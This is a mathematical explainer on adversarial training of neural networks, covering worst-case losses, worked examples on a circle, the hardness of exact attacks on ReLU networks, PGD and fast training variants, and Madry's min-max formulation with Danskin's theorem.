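Worst-case training and a weight penalty also treat large weights differently. Let γᵢ be the distance of example i from the boundary, negative if the model misclassifies the example. Its worst-case loss is φ(−‖w‖(γᵢ − ρ)). If every γᵢ is greater than ρ, scaling up w leaves the boundary unchanged and drives the worst-case logistic loss towards zero, whereas a penalty would grow without limit. If some γᵢ is less than ρ, scaling up w raises that example's loss. Worst-case training therefore favours a boundary at least ρ away from the examples, but does nothing to keep the weights small once it finds one.

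Charles and colleagues also show that the worst-case loss is convex in w when φ is convex, and differentiable everywhere except w = 0 when φ is differentiable and strictly increasing. The earlier problem of two tied worst points with opposing gradients can't arise here, because a linear classifier with nonzero w has only one worst point on a full ball. At w = 0, the output is the same everywhere, so all points tie.

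### The same calculation on the circle

On 𝒳 the adversary can't usually move straight along w, because that would take the input off the sphere. With d = 3, 𝒳 is a circle, and an angle α specifies each point:

$$x(\alpha)=\Big(\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\cos\alpha,\ \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\sin\alpha,\ \tfrac12\Big)$$

Let w = (1, 0, 0), so the model outputs the first entry of its input, and take the single training input at 60 degrees, x = (0.433, 0.75, 0.5), with label 1. Under absolute error, the standard loss is 1 − 0.433 = 0.567.

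With ρ = 0.3, the angular radius is 2·arcsin(0.3/√3) = 19.95 degrees, so the perturbation set is the arc from 40.05 to 79.95 degrees. The output falls steadily along this arc, so it is largest at 40.05 degrees and smallest at 79.95 degrees.

| Point | Output | Absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| Near end of the arc, 40.05° | 0.663 | 0.337 |
| Original input, 60° | 0.433 | 0.567 |
| Far end of the arc, 79.95° | 0.151 | 0.849 |
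| Worst point of the full ball, off the circle | 0.133 | 0.867 |

The worst-case point is (0.151, 0.853, 0.5), and a gradient step on w would use it in place of x. On a full ball, the adversary would choose (0.133, 0.75, 0.5) and add the whole ρ‖w‖ = 0.3 to the loss, but that point has length 0.911 instead of 1, so it isn't a permitted input. Restricting the adversary to the circle reduces the loss it can add by 0.018.

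A similar formula works in any dimension. Let w′ be the weight vector without its last entry, and let β be the angle between w′ and the input without its last entry. The output is (√3/2)‖w′‖cos β plus a constant that the adversary can't alter. The adversary can change β by at most θ, the angular radius of the cap, and the shortest route is along the great circle through the input and the direction of w′. If the output is below the label and β + θ is at most 180 degrees, pushing the output down raises the absolute error by

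$$\|w'\|_2\Big(\rho\sqrt{1-\tfrac{\rho^2}{3}}\;\sin\beta+\frac{\rho^2}{\sqrt3}\cos\beta\Big)$$

For the circle example, this gives 0.849 − 0.567 = 0.282. In high dimensions, a random input is nearly perpendicular to w′, so the second term is close to zero. At ρ = 0.05, the rise is then 99.96% of ρ‖w′‖. The sphere therefore barely restricts the adversary, except that the weight on the constant entry drops out of the calculation.

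### A first-order estimate for networks

A network's output is not linear in the input, but the loss near x is roughly linear wherever it has a gradient. Write g for the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, with the weights fixed. Replacing the loss by its linear approximation turns the inner maximization into the linear problem on a ball, so

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_2\le\rho}\ell\big(f(x+\delta),y\big)\approx\ell\big(f(x),y\big)+\rho\,\|g\|_2$$

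Computing g takes one backward pass through the network, about as much work as computing the gradient for the weights.

On 𝒳, the adversary can't use all of g. The last entry of an input can't change, and a small step along the sphere is orthogonal to x, so the estimate should use only the part of g orthogonal to both x and the last axis. In the circle example, g = (−1, 0, 0), and this part is (−0.75, 0.433, 0), which has length 0.866. The estimate is therefore 0.567 + 0.3 × 0.866 = 0.827.

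The true value is 0.849. The estimate is too low because the loss gets steeper along the arc, with a slope of 0.866 at 60 degrees and 0.985 at the far end. The shortfall shrinks roughly with the square of the radius, from 0.022 at ρ = 0.3 to 0.0007 at ρ = 0.05. The estimate can also be too high, so it is neither an upper nor a lower bound. For an input at 170 degrees, it would be 1.905, but the loss peaks at 1.866 at 180 degrees, inside the arc.

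For networks, a curved loss function can cause a much larger error. For the earlier linear classifier with w = (3, 4) and margin 5, raising ρ to 1 lets the attack reduce the margin to 0, where the logistic loss is 0.693. The first-order estimate is only 0.040, because the logistic loss is almost flat at a margin of 5. Bertsimas and colleagues found that training on this estimate generally worked less well than training on adversarial examples. They had more success when they approximated the network's scores linearly and put the result into the exact loss function. This method is exact for a linear classifier.

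With more than two classes, their improved estimate also uses the separate maximum for each wrong class, which tends to raise it. They compared the estimate with the loss reached by PGD, an attack that repeats small gradient steps, on networks for 46 tabular datasets. Under ℓ∞ caps, the estimate was at least as high as the attack's loss in 99% of checks at radius 0.01 and in 79% at radius 1. Even the 99% result doesn't establish that the estimate is an upper bound on the worst-case loss, because PGD may miss the worst point.

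ReLU creases cause another error. The output of a ReLU network is exactly linear around x only as far as the nearest point where a neuron switches on or off. By the linear formula, some change within a full ball of radius ρ can switch neuron r when

$$|\langle w_r,x\rangle+b_r|<\rho\,\|w_r\|_2$$

This is a weak condition in high dimensions. Zhang and colleagues draw every starting weight and bias of the hidden layer from a normal distribution with variance 1/m. For padded CIFAR-10 inputs, with d = 3,074, and ρ = 0.05, the adversary has about a 95% chance of being able to switch any given neuron, even when restricted to 𝒳. But a change of length 0.05 chosen without regard to the weights switches only about 1% of the neurons. The linear approximation can therefore be good for most changes, but a method that must cover every change has to allow for nearly all the neurons being either on or off.

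The estimate is least useful where the gradient is zero. For example, it misses the spike at every radius around input 0 in the earlier width-three network.

### Why exact solution is hard for ReLU networks

When the set of active neurons is fixed, a two-layer network is linear, and finding its highest output over the matching part of a full ball is a convex problem. An exact method could solve this problem for every on–off pattern and keep the highest output. This is easy on the circle because each neuron switches at no more than two angles, so m neurons cut an arc into at most 2m + 1 pieces. In a higher dimension d, the number of pieces can grow roughly as mᵈ, up to 2ᵐ.

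Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, show that a fast general method probably doesn't exist. They prove that deciding whether any input within given linear limits produces outputs within given linear limits is NP-complete. A proposed answer is quick to check, but a fast way of finding one would also solve a large family of problems for which nobody knows a fast method.

Their proof converts a standard logic problem, 3-SAT, into a network. A 3-SAT problem is a list of clauses such as "A or B or not C", and the question is whether some choice of true and false values satisfies every clause. Write true as 1 and false as 0. A single ReLU is enough to check the example clause:

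$$1-\max\big(0,\ 1-a-b-(1-c)\big)$$

This equals 1 if at least one of the three conditions holds and 0 otherwise. Summing over all the clauses gives an output equal to the number of clauses exactly when the choice satisfies every clause. Finding the highest output over all choices of 0 and 1 would therefore solve 3-SAT.

Real-valued inputs can also lie between 0 and 1, so Katz and colleagues add a test meant to keep each input x within a small ε of 0 or 1. The test requires max(0, ε − x) + max(0, x − 1 + ε) to lie between 0 and ε. As printed, it accepts x = 1/2, which gives a sum of 0. Requiring the sum to be at least ε/2 fixes this, and the rest of the argument then holds.

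This result still leaves a gap, because it allows deep networks and several conditions on the outputs, whereas the adversary here faces one hidden layer, one output and a ball. Froese, Grillo and Skutella (2024), in *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks*, close it. They take a graph, a set of points joined by edges, in which each edge has a positive or negative weight c, and build the network

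$$f(x)=\sum_{\text{edges }ij}c_{ij}\,|x_i-x_j|$$

with two ReLUs per edge. A cut divides the points of the graph into two groups, and its weight is the sum of the weights of the edges between the groups. If the entries of x are sorted by size, each gap between neighbouring values separates the points into a higher and a lower group. The output is the sum of the gaps, each multiplied by the weight of the corresponding cut. It can therefore be positive only if some cut has positive weight, and finding out whether such a cut exists is NP-complete.

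The output of this network doubles when x doubles, so if it is positive anywhere, it is positive at points arbitrarily close to the origin. Shifting the network extends the result to any set that contains a ball. Froese and colleagues conclude that checking whether the output stays below a threshold is hard on every such set, including the full ℓ2 ball. The caps in 𝒳 have no thickness, so the theorem doesn't apply to them directly. However, a cap's projection onto the tangent plane at its centre contains a ball, and the network's first layer can perform that projection, so the problem remains hard. An exact worst-case adversary would solve this problem, because when the label is below all the outputs, the absolute error is largest where the output is largest.

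Sparse or small weights don't make the problem easy either. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) concludes that essentially no algorithm's running time can scale better with the input dimension than that of brute-force enumeration, even for one hidden layer with few non-zero weights per neuron.

These results concern the hardest networks, and a particular network may be much easier. Katz and colleagues extended the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear problems, to split a neuron's two states into separate cases only when necessary. They used it to prove robustness around certain inputs for prototype aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 ReLUs each, for which checking every combination of states would have meant up to 2³⁰⁰ cases.

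### What convex reformulations offer

Another approach is to change the training problem so that the solver never has to attack an arbitrary network. *Efficient Global Optimization of Two-layer ReLU Networks* (Bai, Gautam and Sojoudi, 2022) builds on Pilanci and Ergen's convex reformulation of standard training with a convex loss and a squared weight penalty. The usual problem is not convex in the weights, partly because changing a neuron's weights can switch it on or off at the training inputs. The reformulation lists every on–off pattern a neuron can have across the training set and gives each pattern its own weight vectors, constrained to be consistent with that pattern. The outputs at the training inputs are then linear in these vectors, so the problem is convex and every local minimum is global. If the network is wide enough, this minimum equals that of the original problem. A width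 of n + 1 always suffices, where n is the number of training inputs.

Bai and colleagues extend this to adversarial training for three common losses. The linear formula shows how the problem can stay convex. For a neuron with weight vector v to keep its state throughout a full ball around training input xₖ, it needs

$$s_k\langle v,x_k\rangle\ge\rho\,\|v\|_2$$

where sₖ is 1 if the neuron is on and −1 if it is off. This constraint is convex in v, and when every neuron satisfies it, the network is linear on the whole ball, so its worst-case loss has the exact formula given above. The price is that the constraint rules out any network with a crease inside one of the balls, and one of those might have had a lower worst-case loss.

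The number of patterns is a more serious obstacle. For 100 training examples with 10 independent features, the general upper bound is about 4 × 10¹⁵ patterns. Bai and colleagues therefore sample patterns at random. For standard training, they prove that a sample proportional to the number of training examples makes it unlikely that one more random pattern would lower the loss. With 100 examples and both of their tolerances set to 10%, about 2,070 patterns suffice. They acknowledge that this guarantee does not directly bound the distance to the true minimum.

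Convex relaxations, by contrast, apply to existing networks. They replace each ReLU with a larger convex set of allowed input–output pairs and maximize the loss over that set, which gives an upper bound on the worst-case loss. The relaxation can be exact for a neuron that stays active or stays inactive throughout the ball. For a neuron whose total ranges from −1 to 1, even the tightest convex set allows an output of 0.5 when the total is 0, although the ReLU outputs 0 there.

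De Bartolomeis, Clarysse and colleagues (2023) found in *How robust accuracy suffers from certified training with convex relaxations* that training on such bounds gave lower accuracy than ordinary adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, with an ℓ2 radius of 36/255 or an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255, training with the best relaxation gave up to 25 percentage points more error on unmodified images and up to 15 points more under attack. On MNIST with an ℓ2 radius of 0.75, the gap under attack was 6 points. The errors under attack were measured with AutoAttack, a collection of strong attacks that can still miss the worst point, so the adversarially trained networks may be less robust than these figures suggest. In further ℓ2 experiments on CIFAR-10, the gap widened as the radius grew. De Bartolomeis and colleagues attribute this to the number of neurons that can switch within the ball, because the relaxation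 is loose for those neurons.

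## How the adversarial dataset is rebuilt at each training step

Developers usually can't compute the exact worst point for a network, so they have to train with whatever adversary they can feasibly run. Zhang and colleagues therefore design their training loop, Algorithm 1 in their paper, to accept any ρ-bounded adversary A. It also takes the training set S, the learning rate η and the network's random starting values.

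### One round of the loop

For t = 0, 1, …, T − 1, the loop does the following:

1. Start an empty set S⁽ᵗ⁾.
2. For each training example, compute x̃ᵢ = A(xᵢ, yᵢ, f) with the current weights W⁽ᵗ⁾, and add the pair (x̃ᵢ, yᵢ) to S⁽ᵗ⁾.
3. Take one gradient step on the finished set:

$$W^{(t+1)}=W^{(t)}-\eta\,\nabla_W\mathcal{L}\big(f_{W^{(t)}},S^{(t)}\big)$$

4. Discard S⁽ᵗ⁾ and begin the next round with an empty set.

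All n attacks in a round target the same network, because the weights don't change until the adversarial dataset is complete. Only the weights carry over to the next round.

The loss in step 3 is the current network's robust training loss against A, so a developer can plot it over training by recording it each round, without extra computation.

Each attack perturbs the original input xᵢ, not the previous round's x̃ᵢ, so every perturbation stays within ρ however long training runs. In the circle example, where ρ = 0.3 allows a move of 19.95 degrees, chained attacks could carry an input 0.59 from its original position after two rounds and almost to the opposite side of the circle after nine. By then there would be no reason to think the original label still applied. The search may start elsewhere, such as at a random point, as long as the result lies in the perturbation set centred on xᵢ.

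### The gradient treats the dataset as fixed

As noted earlier, changing the weights changes the adversarial dataset as well as the network's outputs. For one example, the full derivative of the loss has a term for each effect:

$$\frac{d}{dW}\,\ell\big(f_W(\tilde x(W)),y\big)=\underbrace{\nabla_W\,\ell\big(f_W(\tilde x),y\big)}_{\tilde x\ \text{fixed}}+\Big(\frac{\partial\tilde x}{\partial W}\Big)^{\!\top}\nabla_{\tilde x}\,\ell\big(f_W(\tilde x),y\big)$$

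Algorithm 1 uses only the first term. Zhang and colleagues compute the gradient as if S⁽ᵗ⁾ did not depend on the weights.

In the circle example, the second term is zero anyway, because the worst point is the end of the arc and stays there when w changes slightly. Danskin's theorem, covered in the next section, extends this result to exact worst points in general, provided the worst point is unique.

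For weaker attacks, the two gradients can differ. Take the same linear model, with w = (1, 0, 0) and the input (0.433, 0.75, 0.5) labelled 1, but let the adversary subtract 0.1w from the input, without returning it to the circle. The attacked input is (0.333, 0.75, 0.5), and the loss is

$$1-\langle w,x\rangle+0.1\,\|w\|_2^2$$

The full gradient is −x + 0.2w = (−0.233, −0.75, −0.5). With the attacked input held fixed, the gradient is −x + 0.1w = (−0.333, −0.75, −0.5). The fixed-dataset rule leaves out half of the attack's contribution to the gradient because it doesn't account for this adversary moving the input further when the weights are larger.

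Including the second term for a multi-step attack would mean differentiating through every step, which requires second derivatives and a lot of memory. The term is also undefined wherever the attack jumps from one part of the perturbation set to another. Practical code therefore omits it too. For instance, Rivas and Frank (2026), in *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget*, "detach" the attacked inputs before updating their income classifiers, so the software treats the inputs as constants.

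### How a dataset goes stale

One update on the circle is enough to show why the loop discards its dataset. The adversary has placed the point at 79.95 degrees, (0.151, 0.853, 0.5), in the dataset. The output there is 0.151, below the label, so the gradient of the absolute loss is minus the point itself. A step with η = 1 gives

$$w=(1,0,0)+(0.151,\ 0.853,\ 0.5)=(1.151,\ 0.853,\ 0.5)$$

The stored point has length 1, so the step raises its output by 1, to 1.151, and its loss falls from 0.849 to 0.151. But the output is now above the label along the whole arc, so the adversary would push the output up instead of down. The new worst point is at 40.05 degrees, where the output is 1.488 and the loss is 0.488. The worst-case loss is therefore more than three times the loss computed on the old dataset.

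The difference is clearer after a second step with η = 1. On the old dataset, that step lowers the output at 79.95 degrees by 1 and returns the weights to (1, 0, 0), undoing the first step. On a rebuilt dataset, it uses the point at 40.05 degrees and gives w = (0.488, 0.295, 0).

| Weights | Loss at 40.05° | Loss at 60° (original input) | Loss at 79.95° | Worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | 0.337 | 0.567 | 0.849 | 0.849 |
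| After one step | 0.488 | 0.388 | 0.151 | 0.488 |
| After a second step on the old dataset | 0.337 | 0.567 | 0.849 | 0.849 |
| After a second step on a rebuilt dataset | 0.512 | 0.567 | 0.674 | 0.674 |

Training on the rebuilt dataset also does poorly here, because a step size of 1 is far too large for this problem and overshoots every time. Such a large step also makes a stored dataset go out of date unrealistically fast. With η = 0.1, the stored point stays the worst point for six steps, so rebuilding would return the same point six times. After the seventh step, the loss is higher at the near end (0.241) than at the stored point (0.149).

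Taking small steps does not help enough if the dataset is never rebuilt. The loss on the stored point reaches zero at w = (1.128, 0.724, 0.424), so its gradient vanishes and training stops, but the worst-case loss is still 0.364. A worst-case loss of zero is possible, since the weights (0, 0, 2) give the correct output everywhere on the circle. For a linear model, the worst-case loss is convex in w, so small enough steps on rebuilt datasets can bring it as close to zero as desired.

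### Datasets made once

Some developers build the adversarial dataset only once. *Defense Through Diverse Directions* (2020), which calls this offline adversarial training, computes the adversarial examples from an ordinary trained network of the same architecture and adds them permanently to the training set. *A Simple Structure For Building A Robust Model* (2022) stores several versions of each image, made with different attacks, and picks among them at random during training. This takes more storage but makes training faster.

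In *Understanding Deep Learning defenses Against Adversarial Examples Through Visualizations* (2024), retraining on a fixed set of adversarial examples protected the network from about 90% of the known ones, but new examples that fooled the retrained network were easy to find. Adding those to the training set and retraining would start the same cycle again. Algorithm 1 repeats this cycle but takes one gradient step between attacks instead of completing a whole training run.

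A fixed dataset makes more sense when the attacker cannot see the model. Such an attacker may have to rely on examples transferred from another network, and a dataset made from a different network contains such examples. *A Direct Approach to Robust Deep Learning Using Adversarial Networks* (2019) compared training on a fixed set with training against an adversary that kept adapting. Training against the adapting adversary worked better on MNIST, whether or not the attacker knew the model. Across all three of the paper's datasets, however, the comparison was inconclusive for attackers without access to the model.

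### What a fresh dataset costs

A common choice of A is a K-step PGD attack. Under an ℓ2 cap, each step moves the current point a distance α in the direction that raises the loss fastest, and then returns it to the perturbation set if it has left:

$$\tilde x\leftarrow\Pi_{\mathcal{B}_2(x,\rho)}\Big(\tilde x+\alpha\,\frac{g}{\|g\|_2}\Big),\qquad g=\nabla_{\tilde x}\,\ell\big(f(\tilde x),y\big)$$

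Here Π maps a point to the nearest point in the set. For each example, every one of the K steps takes a forward pass to compute the loss and a backward pass to compute g. One more forward–backward pass then gives the gradient for the weights. One round of Algorithm 1 therefore takes n(K + 1) forward–backward passes, compared with n for a step of standard training on the full dataset. For CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images and K = 7, this is 400,000 forward–backward passes per weight update.

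Almost everyone reduces the computation per update by working in minibatches. The developer draws, say, 128 examples, attacks only those, updates the weights, then repeats with the next 128. A run through the whole training set, called an epoch, takes the same 400,000 passes as attacking the full set at once, but it includes 391 updates instead of one. The loop also uses each adversarial example before the weights it was made for change.

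Shafahi, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Training for Free!*, estimate that K-step training takes roughly K + 1 times as much computation as standard training. In their own timings, standard training of a CIFAR-10 network took 780 minutes and training with a seven-step attack took 5,418, which is 6.9 times as long rather than the estimated 8. The timings in *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (2026) imply about 5.5 seconds per epoch for the training itself and 2.6 for each attack step. Attack steps may be faster because they can skip the gradients for the weights. The same paper proposes a method that never differentiates with respect to the input and takes about as long as 2.8 attack steps. This saves a lot of time compared with the 40 steps customary on MNIST, but none compared with one or two.

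Cutting the number of steps can also weaken the adversary because K steps of size α can move an input at most Kα. Rivas and Frank trained with a nominal ℓ∞ radius of 0.3 but took ten steps of 0.01 from the unmodified input, so no entry could change by more than 0.1. They point this out and do not claim to have solved the inner maximization at 0.3.

### Reusing perturbations

With small learning rates, the worst-case point often barely moves between updates, so recomputing it from scratch wastes computation. Several methods try to avoid this by reusing perturbations or gradients. Most of the experiments use ℓ∞ bounds rather than ℓ2, but the training loop has the same structure.

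The backward pass for the weights nearly reaches the input, so continuing it through the first layer gives the gradient with respect to the input with almost no extra computation. Shafahi and colleagues' "free" method computes both gradients in a single backward pass, then updates the weights and the perturbation together. Because one update makes a weak attack, the method repeats each minibatch m times and divides the number of epochs by m, which keeps the total computation equal to that of standard training. The last perturbation becomes the starting point for the next minibatch, clipped to stay within the allowed distance of each new image.

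The perturbation in each pass thus comes from weights that are one update old. On the circle with η = 1, this delay would be a serious problem. The first pass would train on the unmodified input and the second on the point at 79.95 degrees, whose loss would by then be only 0.106, while the worst-case loss would be 0.618. With η = 0.1, the point at 79.95 degrees would still have the highest loss, so the delay would do no harm.

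On CIFAR-10 with the usual 8/255 cap, the free method with eight repeats reached 46.8% accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack after 785 minutes of training. Standard seven-step adversarial training reached 45.8% after 5,418 minutes. With only two repeats, the free method's accuracy under attack dropped to 33.9%. *Improved Diffusion-based Generative Model with Better Adversarial Robustness* (2025) applied the method to image generators and got comparable or better results than PGD training, with a 2.6-fold speed-up. However, *Fast AdvProp* (2022) found that simply recycling the gradients made its training unstable.

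Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, doubted that the carried-over perturbation made the free method work, because a change computed for one image has no obvious relevance to the image in the same place in the next minibatch. They tested this with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), an attack that takes one large step in the sign of each entry's gradient. FGSM training gave 0% accuracy under a strong PGD attack when it started from the unmodified image, 42.4% when it started from the previous minibatch's perturbation, and 44.0% when it started from random noise. The old perturbation was therefore no better than noise, and most of the benefit came from starting away from the original image. An epoch of FGSM training takes about as much computation as two standard epochs.

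Seven-step PGD training gave higher robust accuracy than single-step training in Wong and colleagues' experiments, although they describe the two as equally effective. With the same speed-up techniques applied to all three methods, PGD training reached 50.7% in 69 minutes, free training 46.2% in 21 minutes, and their best single-step model 46.1% in 12 minutes.

A perturbation is more useful when it is reused on the image it was computed for. One way to do this is to store each image's latest perturbation and take a single new step from it in the next epoch. The table compares this with the other methods for one pass through the CIFAR-10 training set, with K = 7, minibatches of 128 and m = 8.

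| Method | Kept between updates | Forward–backward passes per image | Weight updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset made once | The whole adversarial dataset | 1, after 7 in advance | 391 |
| Algorithm 1 | Nothing | 8 | 1 |
| Rebuilding per minibatch | Nothing | 8 | 391 |
| "Free" training | The latest perturbation | 8 | 3,128 |
| One step from a stored perturbation | One perturbation per image | 2 | 391 |

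In *FastAT Benchmark*, Pan and Yao (2026) retrained over twenty methods with the same networks and settings. One of them, FGSM-PGI, starts each attack from information saved in earlier iterations. The accuracies below were measured under AutoAttack. Tiny-ImageNet contains larger images in 200 classes.

| Training method | CIFAR-10 accuracy | Time | Memory | Tiny-ImageNet accuracy | Time | Memory |
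|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD with weight averaging | 50.5% | 7,027 s | 1.4 GB | 19.8% | 28,573 s | 4.6 GB |
| "Free" | 44.3% | 1,979 s | 1.4 GB | 13.5% | 8,293 s | 4.6 GB |
| Single step from random noise | 43.1% | 1,902 s | 1.4 GB | 16.3% | 8,129 s | 4.6 GB |
| FGSM-PGI | 49.9% | 2,647 s | 2.5 GB | 19.6% | 11,200 s | 18.6 GB |

On CIFAR-10, free training is six points behind PGD with weight averaging, which is the fairer comparison because Pan and Yao say they gave every method weight averaging. They also list PGD without it, at 44.3%, which free training roughly matches. FGSM-PGI nearly matches the averaged PGD model in well under half the time, but it needs memory that grows with the dataset. At four bytes per number, storing one perturbation per image takes 0.6 GB for CIFAR-10 and 4.9 GB for Tiny-ImageNet.

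Single-step training can also fail through "catastrophic overfitting", in which accuracy under multi-step attacks collapses to nearly zero within a few epochs while accuracy under the training attack stays high or even rises. The adversarial examples are still recomputed at each step, but they cover too narrow a range of perturbations. *SORA* (Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues, 2026) shows that an affected network can resist perturbations of certain sizes, including some it never trained on, and fail at sizes in between. The earlier adversary that always moved its input right by exactly ρ had the same weakness, since it skipped over the spike.

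One single-step method varies the size of the attack step. It compares the gradient at the start of the attack with the gradient at the attacked point, which the weight update computes anyway, and takes smaller steps when the two disagree. To avoid extra passes, it applies the step size estimated on one minibatch to the next. The rationale is that the weights change only slightly in between and that all minibatches come from the same source. On PathMNIST, a set of medical images, the method reached 35.5% accuracy under AutoAttack, while two earlier single-step methods stayed below 2%.

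Reusing old adversarial examples saves time and may also reduce forgetting. In the circle table, the second step on the rebuilt dataset raised the loss at 79.95 degrees from 0.151 to 0.674, so the model lost most of what it had just learned there. Mahdi, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues (2025), in *MemLoss*, observed similar forgetting in a small two-dimensional problem, where an epoch of training on new adversarial examples caused errors on the previous epoch's. They therefore train on both. On CIFAR-10 with an ℓ2 radius of 128/255, adding the old examples to TRADES, an established method, raised accuracy on unmodified images from 87.4% to 88.8%, and accuracy under attack from 69.0% to 69.1%. The second gain is too small to mean much, particularly because they used performance on the test images to choose which version of each model to keep.

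If training reuses perturbations, the model may also learn to defeat those particular perturbations. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) trains against a single set of perturbations, which it keeps across batches and updates three times on each. It calls this efficient but "not principled", because training could trap the adversary at a poor local maximum and make the adversarial loss useless. For evaluation, it therefore starts a new set of perturbations on every batch and runs the attack for more steps.

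## The min-max formulation of Madry and colleagues

Most methods of adversarial training, including those compared in the last section, start from a formula that Mądry and colleagues published three years before Zhang and colleagues' paper. It begins with the risk, the expected loss on new examples, and lets an adversary change each input first:

$$\min_\theta\ \rho(\theta),\qquad \rho(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}}L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big]$$

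Here θ stands for the weights, 𝒟 for the source of the examples and 𝒮 for the set of permitted changes δ. Mądry and colleagues write ρ(θ) for the objective and ε for the radius, but Zhang and colleagues write ρ for the radius. Below, ρ on its own means the radius.

Mądry and colleagues call this a saddle-point problem. The inner maximization searches for the attack that most increases a given network's loss, and the outer minimization searches for weights that keep the loss low under that attack. The problem is also a zero-sum game, since any increase in the loss helps the adversary and hurts the developer by the same amount.

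### From the expected loss to the training loss

The worst-case robust training loss is the same formula with the training set in place of 𝒟. If each of the n training examples has probability 1/n, the expectation becomes an average. Let 𝒮 contain the changes that keep xᵢ inside its perturbation set, and write the loss as ℓ(f(x), y). The result is

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\ \max_{\tilde x_i\in\mathcal{B}_2(x_i,\rho)}\ell\big(f(\tilde x_i),y_i\big)=\mathcal{L}_{\mathcal{A}^*}(f)$$

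Seidman, Fazlyab and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Learning as Optimal Control*, write the min-max problem as a sum over the training set and credit it to Mądry and colleagues.

For a network chosen in advance, the robust training loss equals ρ(θ) on average over random training sets. Training breaks this equality because it fits the weights to the particular examples in the set. The network with the lowest ρ(θ) has a training loss that averages ρ(θ), but on any given training set another network may have a lower loss. The lowest achievable training loss is therefore, on average, no higher than the lowest achievable ρ(θ), and is usually lower. A developer who reduces the worst-case robust training loss to zero has protected the training examples but still has to test the network on new ones.

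A low worst-case loss guarantees that an adversary can cause errors on only a small share of the examples the loss is averaged over. If a network misclassifies a point, it gives the correct class a probability of at most 1/2, so the cross-entropy there is at least ln 2 ≈ 0.693. A worst-case cross-entropy of 0.07 therefore means that an adversary can cause errors on at most about 10% of the examples. Zhang and colleagues use labels ±1, absolute loss and the sign of the output as the predicted class. Every error then has a loss of at least 1, so a worst-case loss of 0.07 limits errors to 7% of the examples.

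| | Mądry and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Average over | New examples from the source | The n training examples |
| Norm of the limit | Mainly ℓ∞ | ℓ2 |
| Loss | Cross-entropy, one score per class | Lipschitz convex regression loss, one output |
| Adversary in training | PGD from a random start | Any ρ-bounded rule, including the exact argmax |
| Examples per weight update | One minibatch | The whole training set |
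| Permitted inputs | Any point within the limit | Points of 𝒳 within the limit |

The formula of Madry and colleagues does not limit pixel values to a range, but attack code often does. In *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, Robey, Latorre and colleagues (2023) return each attacked image to the part of the ball where all pixel values lie between 0 and 1.

The difference in adversaries matters most, because the theory can assume an adversary that finds the exact argmax, whereas the loss measured against PGD is only a lower bound on the worst-case loss.

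### Projected gradient descent, step by step

For a full ℓ2 ball of radius ρ around x, PGD runs as follows:

1. Pick a random starting point x̃ in the ball.
2. Compute g, the gradient of the loss with respect to the input at x̃, with the weights fixed.
3. Move a distance α along the gradient, to z = x̃ + αg/‖g‖₂.
4. If z is within ρ of x, keep it. Otherwise replace it with the nearest point of the ball:

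$$x+\rho\,\frac{z-x}{\|z-x\|_2}$$

5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until K steps are complete.

Step 3 depends on the norm used to limit the perturbation. *Improving Adversarial Training using Vulnerability-Aware Perturbation Budget* (2024) states the general rule, which under an ℓ∞ limit replaces the gradient with the signs of its entries. Dividing by ‖g‖ keeps the steps from shrinking where the loss is nearly flat. For the logistic loss at a margin of 5, the slope with respect to the margin is only 0.007, so an attack that stepped by αg would hardly move. If g is exactly zero, the direction is undefined and the attack stalls.

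The K steps must add up to at least 2ρ to cross the whole ball. Mądry and colleagues set the total to 2.5 times the radius in their ℓ2 tests, which leaves room for some movement along the boundary. If pixels must stay between 0 and 1, a developer can shrink the change as in step 4 and then clip the pixels to that range. Clipping never moves the image further from x, so the result satisfies both limits, though it isn't always the nearest image that does.

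Zhang and colleagues leave the choice of adversary open, so the following version for 𝒳 is only an illustration. Write the current point as (u, 1/2), where u has length √3/2, and let h be the gradient without its last entry. First remove the part of h that points along u:

$$t=h-\tfrac43\,\langle h,u\rangle\,u$$

The attack then moves u to u + αt/‖t‖₂ and rescales the result to length √3/2, which puts the point back in 𝒳. If the point is more than ρ from x, the attack moves it back along the great circle towards x until it reaches the edge of the cap.

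In the earlier circle example, the model outputs the first entry, the input is at 60 degrees and has label 1, and ρ = 0.3. With α = 0.15 and the input as the starting point, each step covers 9.8 degrees.

| Step | Angle | Absolute loss |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 60° | 0.567 |
| 1 | 69.8° | 0.701 |
| 2 | 79.7° | 0.844 |
| 3, after sliding back to the rim | 79.95° | 0.849 |

PGD reaches the exact worst point in three steps, but changing only the label can make it fail. With label 0.42, the output at the input is 0.433, slightly above the label, so the gradient points towards higher outputs. PGD then ends at 40.05 degrees with a loss of 0.243, although the loss at the other end of the arc is 0.269. PGD reaches that end only if it starts beyond 61 degrees, where the output drops below the label. A random start on the arc does so about 48% of the time.

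### Danskin's theorem

After the attack, Mądry and colleagues update the weights with the gradient at the attacked point. They justify this with Danskin's theorem, a classic result in optimization. For a single example, write g(W, x̃) for the loss at x̃ and F(W) for its maximum over the perturbation set. The theorem requires that:

- the perturbation set is non-empty, closed and bounded, and the loss is continuous;
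- the loss is differentiable in the weights at every point of the set;
- this gradient changes continuously with both the weights and the point.

The maximum then has a slope in every direction h in weight space:

$$F'(W;h)=\max_{\tilde x\in X^*(W)}\big\langle h,\ \nabla_W\,g(W,\tilde x)\big\rangle$$

where X*(W) is the set of all worst points. If there is only one worst point x̃*, then F is differentiable and its gradient is ∇g(W, x̃*).

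The proof bounds the rate at which F rises, first from below and then from above. When the weights change slightly, the adversary can still choose any of the current worst points, so F rises at least as fast as the loss at each of them. As the change shrinks, the worst points for the changed weights approach the old set X*(W), so no other part of the perturbation set can contribute a steeper rise.

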